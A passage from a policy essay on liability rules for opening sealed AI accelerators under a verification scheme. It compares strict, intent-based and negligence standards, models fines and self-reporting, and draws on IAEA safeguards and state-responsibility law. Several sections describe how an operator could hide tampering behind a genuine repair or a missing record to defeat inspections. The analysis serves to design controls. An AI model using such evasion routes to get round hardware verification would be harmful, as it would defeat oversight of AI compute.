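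The Supreme Court reversed this conviction too. It noted that wear and tear alone can sometimes make an ordinary semi-automatic rifle automatic, and that the owner might see no outward sign. It also gave the example of a car whose emissions rise above the legal limit between inspections without the owner's knowledge. The court doubted that Congress meant to send that owner to prison without saying so clearly. An operator whose seal dried out and came loose between inspections would be in much the same position.

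The government argued that proving what gun owners knew would be too hard. The majority replied that juries can infer knowledge from circumstantial evidence. Justice Stevens, one of two dissenters, thought the majority had overridden Congress to avoid a slight possibility of injustice. He believed Congress could reasonably expect people who possess dangerous things to find out whether the law restricts those things.

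Neither decision prevents Congress from creating a strict rule for AI hardware. Both cases were about statutes that left the required state of mind unclear, and *Staples* says that Congress could expressly remove the requirement. The majority also called its ruling narrow and distinguished rifles, which many Americans lawfully own, from hand grenades, whose owners should expect regulation. A large operator that had agreed to have its machines sealed would know that they were under special rules, like a grenade owner. Someone who bought one of the servers second-hand might be as unaware as Staples said he was.

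A US court would probably be more willing to accept strict liability for a modest penalty than for a long prison sentence. Early offences that did not require a guilty mind usually carried small fines or short jail sentences, and the majority in *Staples* treated the possible ten-year sentence as a further sign that Congress had not meant to drop that requirement. A legislature that wanted to imprison people for honest mistakes would need to say so very plainly.

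### What does intent-based liability miss?

A rule based on intent targets cheating directly. Technicians could open a leaking rack immediately, and an operator that reported a torn seal would have little to fear. A conviction would give the public good reason to believe the person had done wrong, which makes a severe penalty easier to justify.

Intent is hard to judge because an operator that cheats can invent an innocent purpose for an opening. At a large site, where accelerators fail every day, it can even wait for a real fault and have the technician alter the machine during the repair, so that the repair order and the broken part are both genuine.

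Companies also divide knowledge between people. A manager might order the alteration, a technician might fit an extra cable without knowing why, and the directors might know nothing about either. To prove intent, the verifier would have to link the manager's order to the technician's work, probably through internal messages that it has no right to read.

In Canadian criminal law, deliberate ignorance of the facts, known as wilful blindness, counts as a guilty state of mind. But merely failing to make the inquiries that a reasonable person would make is not enough for a crime that requires intent. An operator that kept few records and asked few questions could therefore be safer from prosecution than one that investigated every opening.

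*Staples* offers a partial answer, because circumstances can show what someone knew. A counterfeit seal, a deleted log entry or a hidden cable would be strong evidence of intent to deceive the verifier. An intent-based rule might work quite well against an operator caught with one of these, but it would do little when the seal is simply broken and the operator has a plausible repair order.

### Negligence as the middle position

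Negligence lies between these positions because it depends on how careful the operator was, whatever its purpose. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for suing companies that develop AI models, because he considers it more flexible than the alternatives and better at accounting for the benefits that a risky activity brings to others. The second reason also applies to repairs, which are useful but create opportunities for tampering.

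In an ordinary negligence case, the party bringing the claim must prove carelessness. The middle category in *Sault Ste. Marie* makes the defendant prove care instead. Although it is called strict liability, it is therefore close to negligence. The judgment cites Canada's Law Reform Commission, which in 1976 described the typical regulatory offence as one of negligence and wanted the defendant to have to disprove negligence.

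The Supreme Court of Canada held that, to show reasonable care, a company must have set up a proper system to prevent the offence and taken reasonable steps to make the system work. The people who direct the company must have done this themselves. At a data centre, a proper system might include trained technicians, separate lock codes and a procedure for recording each opening. The operator would also need to check that staff followed the procedure.

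An earlier Canadian case shows that ignorance can be careless. A fish company had more than 60,000 pounds of lobster on its premises and said it did not know that some were below the legal size. Its employees were taking lobsters out of boxes and packing them, so a responsible member of staff could easily have found out. Similarly, an operator whose technicians walk past a broken seal every day could not convincingly claim that it did not know.

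Honest mistakes are harder to judge. *Sault Ste. Marie* describes a driver accused of speeding who had relied on a faulty speedometer. One Ontario court accepted this as a defence, but a higher court restored his conviction because it considered speeding an offence of absolute liability. A technician might likewise open a server because a faulty screen wrongly shows that the verifier has approved the repair. If the law allowed a due-diligence defence, an operator that had tested the screen regularly would have a good case.

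A negligence rule has its own weaknesses. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts treat a failure to follow industry standards and best practices as strong evidence of carelessness. Sealed accelerators have no long-established standards or practices, so an operator might learn what counted as reasonable care only after an accident. A clever cheat might also pass the test by keeping excellent records and training its staff well. The rule therefore works better against careless operators than against determined cheats, and the law would still need a separate offence for deliberate tampering.

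### What a fine would have to achieve

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows why the choice of standard matters. Suppose opening a machine for a repair is worth $200,000 to the operator, opening it to tamper is worth $5 million, and the verifier detects half of all openings. The operator opens the machine only if the benefit exceeds the expected fine.

A flat fine would apply to every detected opening, whatever its purpose. The verifier detects half of all openings, so the expected cost of an opening is half the fine. To deter tampering worth $5 million, the fine must therefore exceed $10 million. An honest operator making a repair worth $200,000 would face the same expected cost of more than $5 million, so the fine would deter the repair too.

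A smaller fine doesn't help. A fine between $400,000 and $10 million would stop honest repairs by making them unprofitable, but it wouldn't deter tampering. A fine below $400,000 wouldn't deter either.

Now suppose the operator pays only if the verifier proves intent, and that this succeeds against one detected cheat in five. A cheat then has a 10 per cent chance of paying (0.5 × 0.2), and the fine must exceed $50 million. Suppose also that courts wrongly find intent in 1 per cent of the honest repairs that the verifier detects. The expected cost of an honest repair is then:

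0.5 × 0.01 × $50 million = $250,000

That is more than the repair is worth, so in this example even a rule meant to spare honest operators would stop them from making repairs.

A fine can deter tampering and still allow repairs only if a detected cheat is more than 25 times as likely to pay it as a detected honest repairer, because tampering is worth 25 times as much as a repair. With the figures above, a cheat is only 20 times as likely to pay (20 per cent against 1 per cent). The table adds two sets of assumptions that meet the condition.

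| Rule | Detected cheats who pay | Detected honest repairers who pay | Fine needed to deter tampering | Expected cost of an honest repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fine | 100% | 100% | Over $10 million | $5 million |
| Proof of intent, weak evidence | 20% | 1% | Over $50 million | $250,000 |
| Proof of intent, better evidence | 50% | 1% | Over $20 million | $100,000 |
| Due-diligence defence | 80% | 2% | Over $12.5 million | $125,000 |

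Better evidence lowers the fine needed to deter cheating, which also lowers the cost of each wrongful finding. The result in the due-diligence row depends heavily on honest operators being able to prove they took care. If 5 per cent of them failed to do so instead of 2 per cent, the expected cost of a repair would rise to $312,500, and repairs would stop again. So although the model shows that no flat fine of any size can work here, it does not show that a due-diligence defence is always better than proof of intent.

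### What the model leaves out

In the model, the verifier is equally likely to detect a repair and an act of tampering. But an honest operator might report every repair. With a due-diligence defence, that would double its expected cost from $125,000 to $250,000, again more than the repair is worth, unless courts made fewer mistakes about openings that operators had reported. A cheat, meanwhile, would try to reduce its chance of detection below one half.

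It also assumes that the operator can pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a company's financial resources limit what a court can make it pay, so liability cannot fully deter harms that exceed them. If a company had only $30 million, a 10 per cent chance of a $50 million fine would cost it an expected $3 million, because it could lose no more than it had. Tampering worth $5 million would still be profitable, even if the fine were raised to $500 million.

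The chance of proving intent may depend on the size of the fine. A court may want stronger evidence before it imposes $50 million than before it imposes $50,000. If only one in ten detected cheats then paid, instead of one in five, the fine would have to rise to $100 million to deter cheating as much, and the court might become even more cautious.

A manager may also fear prison or a ruined reputation more than a fine on the company, and a rival state may value tampering for reasons that can't be measured in money. The model includes the value of tampering to the operator but not the harm to others. If one hidden opening could cause a catastrophe, a verifier might reasonably accept many lost repairs to prevent it. Some repairs are worth far more than $200,000. If a leak threatened $6 million of equipment, the operator would open the rack despite a flat fine of slightly over $10 million, because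 it would have only an even chance of having to pay.

Finally, the model covers one opening at a time, but a large site may need about 9,000 repairs a year. If the verifier detected half of them and courts wrongly found intent in 1 per cent of those, the operator would face 45 wrongful findings and $2.25 billion in fines each year. The due-diligence figures give 90 wrongful findings but lower total fines, about $1.1 billion. No honest operator would accept either outcome, and no court could examine thousands of openings carefully enough to avoid such mistakes. Whichever standard a legislature chose, it would need a way to clear routine repairs without a court judging each one.

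## Which rules could punish tampering and still allow repairs?

A legislature could allow routine repairs without involving a court by permitting any opening that the operator reports and the verifier can check. The offence would be opening a machine without reporting it. Nobody appears to have published such a scheme for AI accelerators. The version described here combines the EU's tachograph rules with nuclear inspection practice, and its dollar amounts are illustrative.

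### How notice-and-reseal would work

Suppose a GPU in rack 14 keeps reporting memory errors and needs replacing. The repair would go as follows:

1. The operator tells the verifier which machine it wants to open, what is wrong with it, who will do the work and how long it should take. In an emergency, the technician opens the rack at once and the operator sends the same details within a few hours.
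2. The door system and the cameras record the technician's visit. If the seal can record times, it logs when the rack was open. The technician keeps every piece of the old seal for the verifier.
3. An inspector checks the identities of the old and new GPUs, compares the inside of the enclosure with earlier photographs and looks for anything that does not belong there.
4. The inspector fits a new seal and records its identity.
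5. The verifier compares the notice with the camera footage, the door log, the list of parts and the old seal. If they agree, it closes the case. Until then, it treats the machine's records since the opening as unverified.

An operator that follows these steps has a safe harbour, meaning it cannot be penalised for opening the hardware. The protection covers only the opening, so a correctly completed notice is no defence if the inspector finds a hidden cable.

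The notice can be short. Statens vegvesen's *Written statement on the removal or breakage of a tachograph seal*, the Norwegian road authority's copy of the form for lorries, has 12 fields. They include the date, the time, the reason, the number of the removed seal and the name of the person responsible. That person and the driver both sign the form. In a data centre, the seal number would let the verifier check that the pieces it receives come from the seal it fitted. A second signature would make it harder for one dishonest technician to invent a repair.

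The verifier also needs a procedure for when it opens a machine itself. Under the UK text of *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), control officers who break a tachograph seal during a check may replace it if they carry sealing equipment and a unique mark. A similar mark would let an operator prove that an inspector, rather than its own staff, had last opened a machine.

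Deadlines could differ between sites. The IAEA's model arrangements have a general part, which sets procedures and time limits for a whole country, and a separate attachment for each facility. A data centre with inspectors permanently on site might have to reseal a rack the same day, while a remote one might have three days but have to keep the rack switched off.

The rule also has to say when the reporting deadline begins. The early text of the Chip Security Act on the House Select Committee on China's website tied the duty to report to "credible information" about tampering, which an operator that never looked at its seals might never obtain. Under US guidance for exporters, according to Avellar and Grunewald, warning signs in a transaction create a duty to inquire, and an exporter can't avoid liability by avoiding the information. For seals, the deadline could similarly begin when the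 operator noticed the break or when a reasonable routine check would have revealed it.

### Why honest operators would report

In the earlier example, no flat fine could deter tampering without also stopping repairs. A repair was worth $200,000 to the operator, tampering was worth $5 million, and the verifier detected half of all openings. Now suppose that reporting an opening costs the operator $20,000 for the inspector's time, the new seal and the delay, and that the fine for an unreported opening is $12 million.

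| What the operator does | Benefit | Expected cost | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs and reports | $200,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| Repairs and stays silent | $200,000 | $6 million | No |
| Tampers and stays silent | $5 million | $6 million | No |
| Tampers during a reported repair that nobody inspects | $5 million | $20,000 | Yes |

The large fine no longer stops repairs because an honest operator can avoid it by reporting, which costs $20,000. The operator would report even if it thought discovery was unlikely, because silence costs less on average only if the chance of discovery is below about 1 in 600.

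Honest operators will sometimes forget to report a repair. If they forget one in 1,000, the fine adds an average of $6,000 to the cost of each repair, which is tolerable. If they forget more than about 3 per cent, repairs stop being worthwhile. Even at one in 1,000, the operator of a large site with 9,000 repairs a year would forget to report nine. The verifier would detect four or five of them, and the fines would average $54 million a year. That is a lot to pay for clerical errors, and a good reason not to impose the same large fine for every silent opening.

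Intent is also easier to prove if the offence is failing to report an opening. The verifier has to show only that the operator knew about the opening and chose to hide it, not what the technician meant to do inside the machine.

### How much should a report cost?

Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) is a classic economic analysis of confession. In its basic model, an authority examines people at random and fines those found to have done something harmful. People can instead confess, pay a fixed charge and avoid examination.

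If the charge for confessing equals the expected fine for staying silent, or is slightly lower, everyone who does the harmful act will confess. With a $12 million fine and an even chance of detection, the charge would be $6 million. The act is no more attractive than before, because it costs the same on average. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to examine people who have confessed, and people who dislike risk are better off paying a known amount. The result also holds for accidents, such as when a firm takes precautions against a chemical spill and reports one if it happens.

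The model covers harmful acts, which the charge is meant to discourage. Repairs are useful, so only part of the result applies to them. Operators would stay silent if the charge were above $6 million, but the charge for an ordinary repair should be far below that ceiling. Accidents fall between harmful acts and repairs. If a trolley tears a seal, charging the operator the cost of the inspection gives it some reason to widen the aisle but little reason to hide the damage.

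Kaplow and Shavell conclude that the discount for confessing should shrink as the evidence against someone grows. Suppose an operator failed to report an opening, faces a $12 million fine if caught, and now wants to confess. If the chance of detection is 50 per cent, a discount of up to $6 million makes sense. Once the verifier has announced that it will inspect that rack, the chance might rise to 95 per cent, and the discount should fall to about $600,000. After an inspector has found the broken seal, a confession should earn no discount.

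If late reports earned a generous discount, an operator could keep quiet about its repairs and report them only when inspectors chose the rack. With an even chance of being chosen, this would be cheaper than prompt reporting unless the charge for a late report exceeded $40,000. A charge that high is easy to set for repairs. But a tamperer could also wait, then describe its opening as a repair that somebody forgot to report. If a late report ended the matter, the charge would have to exceed $10 million to deter tampering. A late report should therefore reduce the penalty for silence, but inspectors should always examine the machine fully.

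People may stay silent even when confessing would leave them better off. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that some underestimate the chance or size of the penalty, and that others do not realise what they have done. For example, the offer of a reduced penalty will not prompt a technician to report breaking a seal they mistook for a warranty sticker. Kaplow and Shavell also think that many real reductions are too small to persuade people to come forward.

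They add that confession saves little enforcement effort where officers watch everyone anyway, as traffic police do at the roadside. The same is true of rival states that permanently station guards and cameras at each other's data centres. Reports would not reduce the number of guards, but they would still be useful because the guards would know which openings to expect.

### Tampering behind a genuine repair

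The notice-and-reseal rule works badly against an operator that waits for a real fault, reports it and alters the machine during the repair. If nobody inspects the work, the operator pays $20,000 for an opportunity worth $5 million.

Kaplow and Shavell studied this problem in a second model, in which people can commit several harmful acts and might confess to a minor one to hide a serious one. The authority has to keep examining people who admit to minor acts, and can stop only for those who admit to the worst. An examination that confirms the report leads to no further penalty, while a false report leads to the maximum. The share of reports that the authority must examine is:

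(charge for the worst act − charge for the reported act) ÷ (maximum penalty − charge for the reported act)

To deter tampering worth $5 million, the charge for admitting to it must be at least $5 million. The charge for a reported repair is $20,000. The verifier must examine about 42 per cent of reported repairs if the maximum penalty is $12 million, or 10 per cent if it is $50 million.

The corresponding rates for operators that report nothing are almost the same, because $20,000 is tiny compared with the value of tampering. So reporting a repair should spare an operator the fine for not reporting, but it should barely reduce the chance of inspection. A scheme that saved money by not inspecting reported repairs would lose most of its deterrent effect.

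These rates assume that an examination always detects tampering. The laboratory in the earlier example detected only 80 per cent of altered machines and wrongly reported tampering in 1 per cent of the others. With those error rates, the verifier at a site with 9,000 repairs a year would need about 4,700 examinations a year if the maximum penalty were $12 million, or 1,100 if it were $50 million. An honest operator would then face about 47 or 11 false findings a year. In both cases it would pay around $560 million a year in undeserved penalties, or roughly $62,000 per repair. Repairs would still be worthwhile, but the operator would have a strong reason to leave the scheme if it could.

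Requiring a second, independent examination before any penalty would cut undeserved penalties from $560 million to about $7 million, because only 1 in 10,000 honest repairs would fail both tests. The two tests together would recognise 64 per cent of altered machines, compared with 80 per cent for one test, so the verifier would have to examine more repairs, about 5,800 or 1,400 a year. These figures assume that the two tests' errors are independent.

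After a repair, the inspector must examine everything the technician could have reached inside the enclosure, because a careful tamperer would leave the replaced GPU alone and alter one of its neighbours. A tray holds fewer components to examine than a whole rack, which is another reason to prefer trays as the enclosure.

Even a perfect examination would miss a cable that a technician connected during the repair and removed before the inspector arrived. The safe harbour should therefore require recorded access as well as a notice. If a power failure turned the cameras off, the operator should not be punished, but the verifier should examine the rack fully and disregard its records for that period.

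The verifier can also easily check how long the rack was open. If the operator expected a repair to take one hour and the rack was open for six, the rules should require an explanation for the extra five. The verifier can compare reports over time as well. If an operator reports far more emergencies than similar sites do, the cause may just be poor pumps, but an inspector should examine them.

### Who has to prove what?

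Some openings will still go unreported. A legislature could presume that these were tampering unless the operator shows otherwise, allow a due diligence defence, or set tiered penalties that rise with fault.

| Rule for an unreported opening | What the verifier must prove | What the operator must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuttable presumption of tampering | The opening, and preferably a second sign such as an undeclared cable | An innocent explanation |
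| Due-diligence defence | The opening | That it took reasonable care to prevent and report openings |
| Tiered sanctions | The opening for the lowest penalty, intent for the highest | Reasonable care, to avoid the middle penalty |

Under a weak presumption, the operator has to offer some evidence of an innocent explanation, and the verifier must then prove tampering in the ordinary way. Under a strong one, the operator has to convince the court of an innocent explanation. Ramakrishnan proposes something closer to the weak kind for harm caused by AI models. If a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people can legitimately expect, an injured person could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness, though the jury could still side with the developer. By analogy, an unreported opening could be enough to start a case for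 carelessness but not to win one for tampering.

A strong presumption of tampering is dangerous even in a scheme with good reporting. Kaplow and Shavell note that in their model, if the incentives work perfectly, every guilty person confesses, so everyone punished for silence is an innocent person whom the authority has misjudged. In any real scheme, some tamperers will gamble on silence. But as honest operators report more of their openings, the remaining innocent cases will increasingly be seals that failed unnoticed and openings that nobody told the operator about. In those cases the operator has no explanation to offer. The presumption should therefore apply only when there is a second sign of tampering, as the earlier Bayes example suggested.

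The due-diligence defence relies on evidence that an operator can reasonably be expected to have, such as training records, access rules and a schedule of seal checks. It is fair to a careful operator even when nobody knows who broke the seal, but an operator who cheats and keeps excellent records could also escape liability.

Tiered sanctions avoid making one question decide everything. One possible scale for an unreported opening is:

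- an automatic charge of $100,000, whatever the reason
- a penalty of $1 million if the operator cannot prove that it took reasonable care
- a penalty of $50 million if the verifier proves that the operator tampered or deliberately hid the opening.

The verifier's burden of proof rises with the penalty. This seems fair, and it suits the evidence each side holds, because the operator has the training records and the verifier has the seals. The automatic charge needs no trial, so courts would hear only disputed cases.

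The penalty scale can deter silent tampering even if intent is hard to prove. Suppose the verifier proves intent against one in five of the tamperers it detects. Those tamperers pay $50 million and the others pay $1 million for carelessness, so the average penalty is $10.8 million. With a 50% chance of detection, a tamperer's expected penalty is $5.4 million, slightly more than the $5 million it would gain.

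Honest mistakes would cost operators much less. Suppose courts wrongly find intent in 1 per cent of the honest but unreported openings that the verifier detects, find carelessness in 30 per cent, and impose only the automatic charge on the rest. The average penalty would then be about $870,000. For the operator that forgets to report nine repairs a year, expected fines would fall from $54 million to about $4 million.

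The scale has less margin for error than these figures suggest. If the verifier proved intent against one tamperer in ten instead of one in five, the expected penalty would fall to about $3 million and silent tampering would be profitable. The legislature could raise the top penalty, but courts might then demand stronger proof. It would be better to give the verifier more evidence of concealment, for example with logs that the operator can't edit and seals that record times.

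### Five cases under three rules

The table applies three rules to five openings. The strict rule imposes the full fine for any opening and allows no defence. The intent-based rule imposes a penalty only if the verifier proves a forbidden purpose. The tiered rule combines notice-and-reseal with the scale above.

| Case | Strict rule | Intent-based rule | Tiered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant leaks at night. A technician opens the rack at once and the operator reports it within the hour. | Full fine | No penalty | $20,000 for inspection and a new seal |
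| An untrained technician peels off a seal and tells nobody. An inspector finds out three months later. | Full fine | No penalty | $1 million, or $100,000 if the operator proves reasonable care |
| A seal fails with age. The operator finds it during a routine check and reports it. | No fine in principle, but full fine if the court treats the broken seal as proof of an opening | No penalty | No charge if a laboratory confirms the cause, otherwise $20,000 |
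| Another tenant's staff open the wrong rack. The operator sees it on camera the next day and reports it. | Full fine | No penalty | $20,000 at first, more if poor access control allowed it |
| A technician replaces a faulty GPU, reports the repair and hides a device in the rack. | Full fine, the same as for an honest repair | Severe penalty if the verifier finds the device and proves its purpose | $50 million if the verifier finds the device and proves intent, otherwise $20,000 |

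The coolant leak is the easiest case because only the strict rule punishes the technician for doing the right thing. But the technician opened the hardware at night and in a hurry, which are good conditions for tampering, so the $20,000 should pay for a full examination and not just a new seal.

The intent-based rule works worst in the case of the untrained technician. The operator pays nothing, so it has no financial reason to train anybody, and the verifier has lost three months of reliable records from that rack. Under the strict rule, a due-diligence defence would help this operator only if it could show that it normally trained its staff and had somehow missed this technician. The tiered rule gives the operator a reason to train people and limits how much one mistake can cost it.

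A seal can age without anyone doing anything wrong, so the rules need to settle who pays for it. If the verifier chose the seal and set its replacement date, charging the operator would make it pay for the verifier's decision. If the operator kept the rack hotter than the seal's specifications allow, the operator should pay. When the laboratory can't tell ageing from tampering, a charge of $20,000 per seal is modest, but an operator with hundreds of such seals might object, since it would owe $2 million for every hundred. It could fairly ask the verifier to use better seals.

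Under any of the rules, catching the disguised alteration requires a good inspection. The strict rule appears to do best because the operator pays whether or not anyone finds the device, but the operator pays the same amount for replacing a fan. The tiered rule treats the two differently only if the inspector finds the device. If a legislature adopted the tiered rule and then cut the inspection budget, tamperers would pay only $20,000.

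The operator still gets the bill for the tenant's mistake, even though it reported the mistake promptly and may have had good locks. The tenant, whose staff opened the rack, pays nothing under any of the three rules as they stand. The two companies could settle a $20,000 charge through their lease, but a $50 million penalty would be too large for that if it turned out that the tenant had opened the rack on purpose.

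## Who should answer for an opening, and what changes when it is a state?

At least eight parties, including a data centre's operator and its tenants, can affect a seal or the evidence about it. The allocation of liability suggested below applies general ideas from accident law. It does not describe an existing scheme, and its amounts are illustrative.

| Party | What it controls | What it can prove | What it can pay |
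|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Who runs the chips, and on what terms | Purchases and leases | A great deal, since it owns the chips |
| Data-centre operator | Doors, locks, cameras and repair procedures | Most of what happened on the site | Large fines, unless it is a shell company |
| Cloud tenant | Its own staff and programs | Which jobs it ran | Anything from very little to billions |
| Repair contractor | How its technicians work | Work orders and parts used | Modest sums, or more with insurance |
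| Technician | The opening itself | What they saw and did | Very little |
| Later buyer | The machine after the sale | Its condition on arrival, if anyone checked | Varies widely |
| Seal or chip maker | Design, sensors and quality control | Test results and faults in a batch | A lot for a large chipmaker, little for a small seal maker |
| Verifier and its inspectors | The choice of seal, inspections and resealing | Earlier photographs and seal records | A lot for the verifier, little for an inspector |

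The operator usually controls the building, holds the best records and has money, so it makes sense for the verifier to charge the operator first. A wealthy owner could get round this by hiring a new company with few assets to run its chips. The owner should therefore have to pay whatever its operator can't.

Personal penalties should apply only to people who knowingly tamper or hide an opening, because technicians are very good witnesses and fines would discourage them from speaking. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking a wide range of claims about AI development. But a technician who could lose a year's wages over a torn label would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

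A server's seal may already be broken when someone buys it secondhand. Nuclear safeguards deal with a similar problem when material crosses a border. The two states agree in advance when responsibility passes from one to the other, and it must pass by the time the material arrives. Similarly, the server's seller could remain liable until the verifier has checked the seal and registered the buyer.

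Inspectors can also damage equipment. Under the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, they may not operate a facility themselves and must ask its operator to do so. The state may send someone to accompany them, who can act as a witness if they break something. Inspectors have legal immunities, and the agreement leaves claims for damage to be settled between the state and the IAEA. If an AI treaty copied these terms, a company with a ruined server would have to ask its own government to pursue the claim.

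### Should the party that can prevent an opening most cheaply pay?

A common principle in the economics of accidents is to put liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose tenants' staff open the wrong rack ten times a year, and each mistake costs $20,000 for inspection and a new seal. For $50,000 a year, the operator could give every rack its own lock code, preventing nine of the mistakes and saving $180,000. The tenants could instead spend $120,000 a year on training, but that would prevent only five mistakes and save $100,000. Only the locks would save more than they cost, so this principle would make the operator liable.

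The operator will buy the locks if it has to pay for the mistakes. If the tenants pay instead, they have to persuade the operator to change the locks, because they can't do it themselves. A single large tenant could require the change in its lease, but fifty small tenants would find this harder because each would hope that the others would pay.

The law should adapt the principle to sealed hardware by holding liable whoever can most cheaply prevent an *unrecorded* opening, because the cheapest way to prevent any opening may be to leave a broken machine unrepaired. Who that is depends on why the seal broke. It is the operator if a trolley hit the machine, or the seal's maker if the glue was weak. If nobody knows the cause, the operator should be liable by default because it holds most of the evidence.

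Who could have prevented tampering cheaply is also a poor guide to who should pay when it is deliberate. An operator might have stopped a tenant from hiding a device in a rack by adding a guard, but the tenant still cheated. Under the tiered scale described earlier, the operator could owe the lower charges, and whoever ordered, carried out or hid the tampering could owe the $50 million penalty. An operator might then use a tenant with no assets to tamper on its behalf. To prevent this, the verifier could require a deposit from any tenant whose staff can physically reach the machines, which many cloud tenants never need to do.

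### Contribution, insurance and deposits

After paying the verifier, the operator could recover part of the money from others at fault, which lawyers call contribution. The verifier would not have to wait for them to settle who owes what. Suppose a contractor's technician peels off a seal and the operator has to pay $1 million. A court finds the contractor 60 per cent responsible because it trained the technician poorly, and the operator 40 per cent responsible because the label was unclear. The operator can claim $600,000 from the contractor. If the contractor has only $200,000, the operator bears the other $800,000, which gives it a reason to hire contractors that have insurance.

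Insurance is well suited to accidents, but it should not cover deliberate tampering. An insurer could charge less for a site with reliable cameras and complete repair records, and would have its own reason to check them. The operator should still pay part of each loss, or it would gain little from being careful. Premiums may be high at first because insurers have no record of how often sealed accelerators lead to claims.

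Deposits address the problem that a company can't lose more than it has. For a company with only $30 million, the expected penalty for silent tampering under the tiered scale would fall from $5.4 million to $3.4 million, less than the $5 million it would gain. A $50 million cash deposit would restore the deterrent, because the owners would first have to put more of their own money at risk.

A bank guarantee would do less. The bank would pay the verifier the full $50 million but could recover only $30 million from the company, so the guarantee would not make the penalty a stronger deterrent. It would help mainly if the bank investigated the company first or demanded security from its owners.

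Deposits are expensive for honest companies too. If a company could earn 5 per cent elsewhere, locking up $50 million would cost it $2.5 million a year. The verifier could base the deposit on the number of accelerators, or use the accelerators as security. At $40,000 each, 1,000 of them would be worth $40 million.

### When a false alarm destroys a working chip

The hardest case for makers and verifiers is an enclosure that disables a healthy accelerator by mistake. The site in the earlier example, with 100,000 enclosures, had about 100 false triggers a year. At $40,000 per chip, that is a loss of $4 million a year, or $40 for each accelerator on the site. Over five years the loss comes to 0.5 per cent of the purchase price, which buyers could probably accept, but it is harder to decide who should pay it.

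The operator will say that the sensor failed, while the maker will say that the operator let the rack overheat or that someone tried to break in. An operator who tried to break in and failed would also report a false alarm, and might even ask for a new chip. To settle such disputes, the enclosure could regularly send signed sensor readings to off-site storage, and a laboratory could examine the remains. Compensation should cover only the chip's current value, because otherwise an operator could profit by setting off the alarms on its oldest machines.

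Liability also affects how sensitive a sensor the maker builds. A maker that pays for false alarms but not for missed intrusions, many of which will never come to light, will prefer a less sensitive sensor. A verifier that pays for neither will prefer a highly sensitive one.

A reasonable compromise would be for the verifier to set the sensitivity and publish the false-alarm rate it accepts. The verifier would pay for false alarms within that rate, the maker would pay for any excess, and the operator would pay if it had exceeded the temperature limits. If 100 false alarms were expected each year, the maker could start paying at the 121st, since chance alone would produce that many in about 2 per cent of years. Paying for destroyed chips would also give the verifier a reason to consider whether it needs a destructive alarm.

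This arrangement could still fail after a large accident. If a cooling failure destroyed 1,000 chips, the loss would be $40 million, more than a small enclosure maker could pay. The maker would therefore need insurance or a shared compensation fund.

A seal that misses intrusions could cost even more. If a site used only one model of seal and researchers found a way to defeat it, the verifier might have to examine all 100,000 machines again, which would cost $2 billion at $20,000 each. A maker that had hidden the flaw should pay what it can, but the verifier would bear most of the loss, so it should use more than one model.

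### When does a company's act count as the state's?

These arrangements need a government that can make companies pay. Between rival states, the verifier may first have to show that the other government was responsible for the opening.

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, sets out the usual tests in its articles on state responsibility. Private conduct generally does not count as the state's unless the company is using public powers the state has given it, or is acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. For example, if a private railway has police powers, its arrests count as acts of the state but its ticket sales do not.

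The table applies these tests to a data centre.

| Who opens the racks | Is it the state's act? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry officials on duty | Yes | They are part of the state |
| A private company, on a ministry's orders | Yes | It acts on the state's instructions |
| A company with legal authority to manage treaty seals, against its orders | Probably | It is using public powers, even if it misuses them |
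| A state-owned company, for commercial reasons | Probably not | Ownership alone is not enough |
| A subsidised company, in secret | Not without evidence of instructions or control | Financial support alone is not enough |

A government may prefer to have an outsider open the hardware. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, recall that the FBI wanted Apple's help to get into a suspected terrorist's iPhone, and eventually hired a private party to break into it. That was a domestic investigation, not a treaty violation, but if a government hired a contractor to open a sealed server, the opening would count as the government's own act.

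In 1898 Spain defended the rule about disobedient officials on the practical ground that, without it, there would usually be no way to prove whether an official had acted on orders. The same problem of proof arises when a company is not using public powers. In a case about US support for Nicaragua's contra rebels, the International Court of Justice held that US funding and the rebels' general dependence on the US were not enough to make it responsible for everything they did. To be responsible, the US had to have effective control of the operations in which the violations took place. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test, overall control, for organised armed groups, but it was deciding a different legal question.

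A rival state would rarely have enough evidence to meet the stricter test, because the orders would be in another government's files. A treaty can avoid much of this problem by giving the state duties of its own. Under the IAEA's model agreement, a state accepts safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, including material in private hands. An AI treaty could require each state to report on every registered accelerator in its territory and provide access to it, regardless of who opened it.

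### Why fines do not work between rivals

No court can collect a fine from a powerful state that refuses to pay. If the verifier fined the company instead, the company's government could quietly refund the money. The two states could each leave a deposit with a neutral country, but a government that expected a decisive military advantage from cheating would probably give up the deposit. The main consequence of being caught by a rival is that the rival may stop restraining itself.

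Safeguards agreements do not rely on fines. Under the model agreement, the IAEA's Board of Governors can find that the agency is unable to verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. The Board doesn't have to prove that anyone diverted material or intended to, and the state can't take the finding to arbitration, as it can many other disputes. The state must get every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board, which can then take the matter further, including to the UN Security Council.

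This approach suits seals, because a broken seal can leave a gap in the verifier's knowledge without proving that anyone cheated.

### The duty to report a change in containment

Paragraph 68 of the model agreement, INFCIRC/153, requires a state to send a special report without delay if it may have lost nuclear material above an agreed limit, or if containment has unexpectedly changed so that someone could remove material without authorisation. The state must report such a change even if nothing is missing and nobody is at fault. The IAEA can then ask for more details and, after consulting the state, carry out a special inspection.

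An equivalent rule for AI would cover any unexpected change that let someone alter or use accelerators unobserved. A scheduled repair would go through the ordinary notice procedure, while a torn seal or a power failure that stopped the cameras would need a special report.

A state also needs a domestic rule requiring companies to report to it, because it can't report what they hide. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 75.36 Special reports*, in a version archived in 2012, requires companies whose facilities are under IAEA safeguards to telephone the Commission immediately in such situations. The company therefore answers to its government, which answers to the IAEA.

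### North Korea and Iran remove their seals

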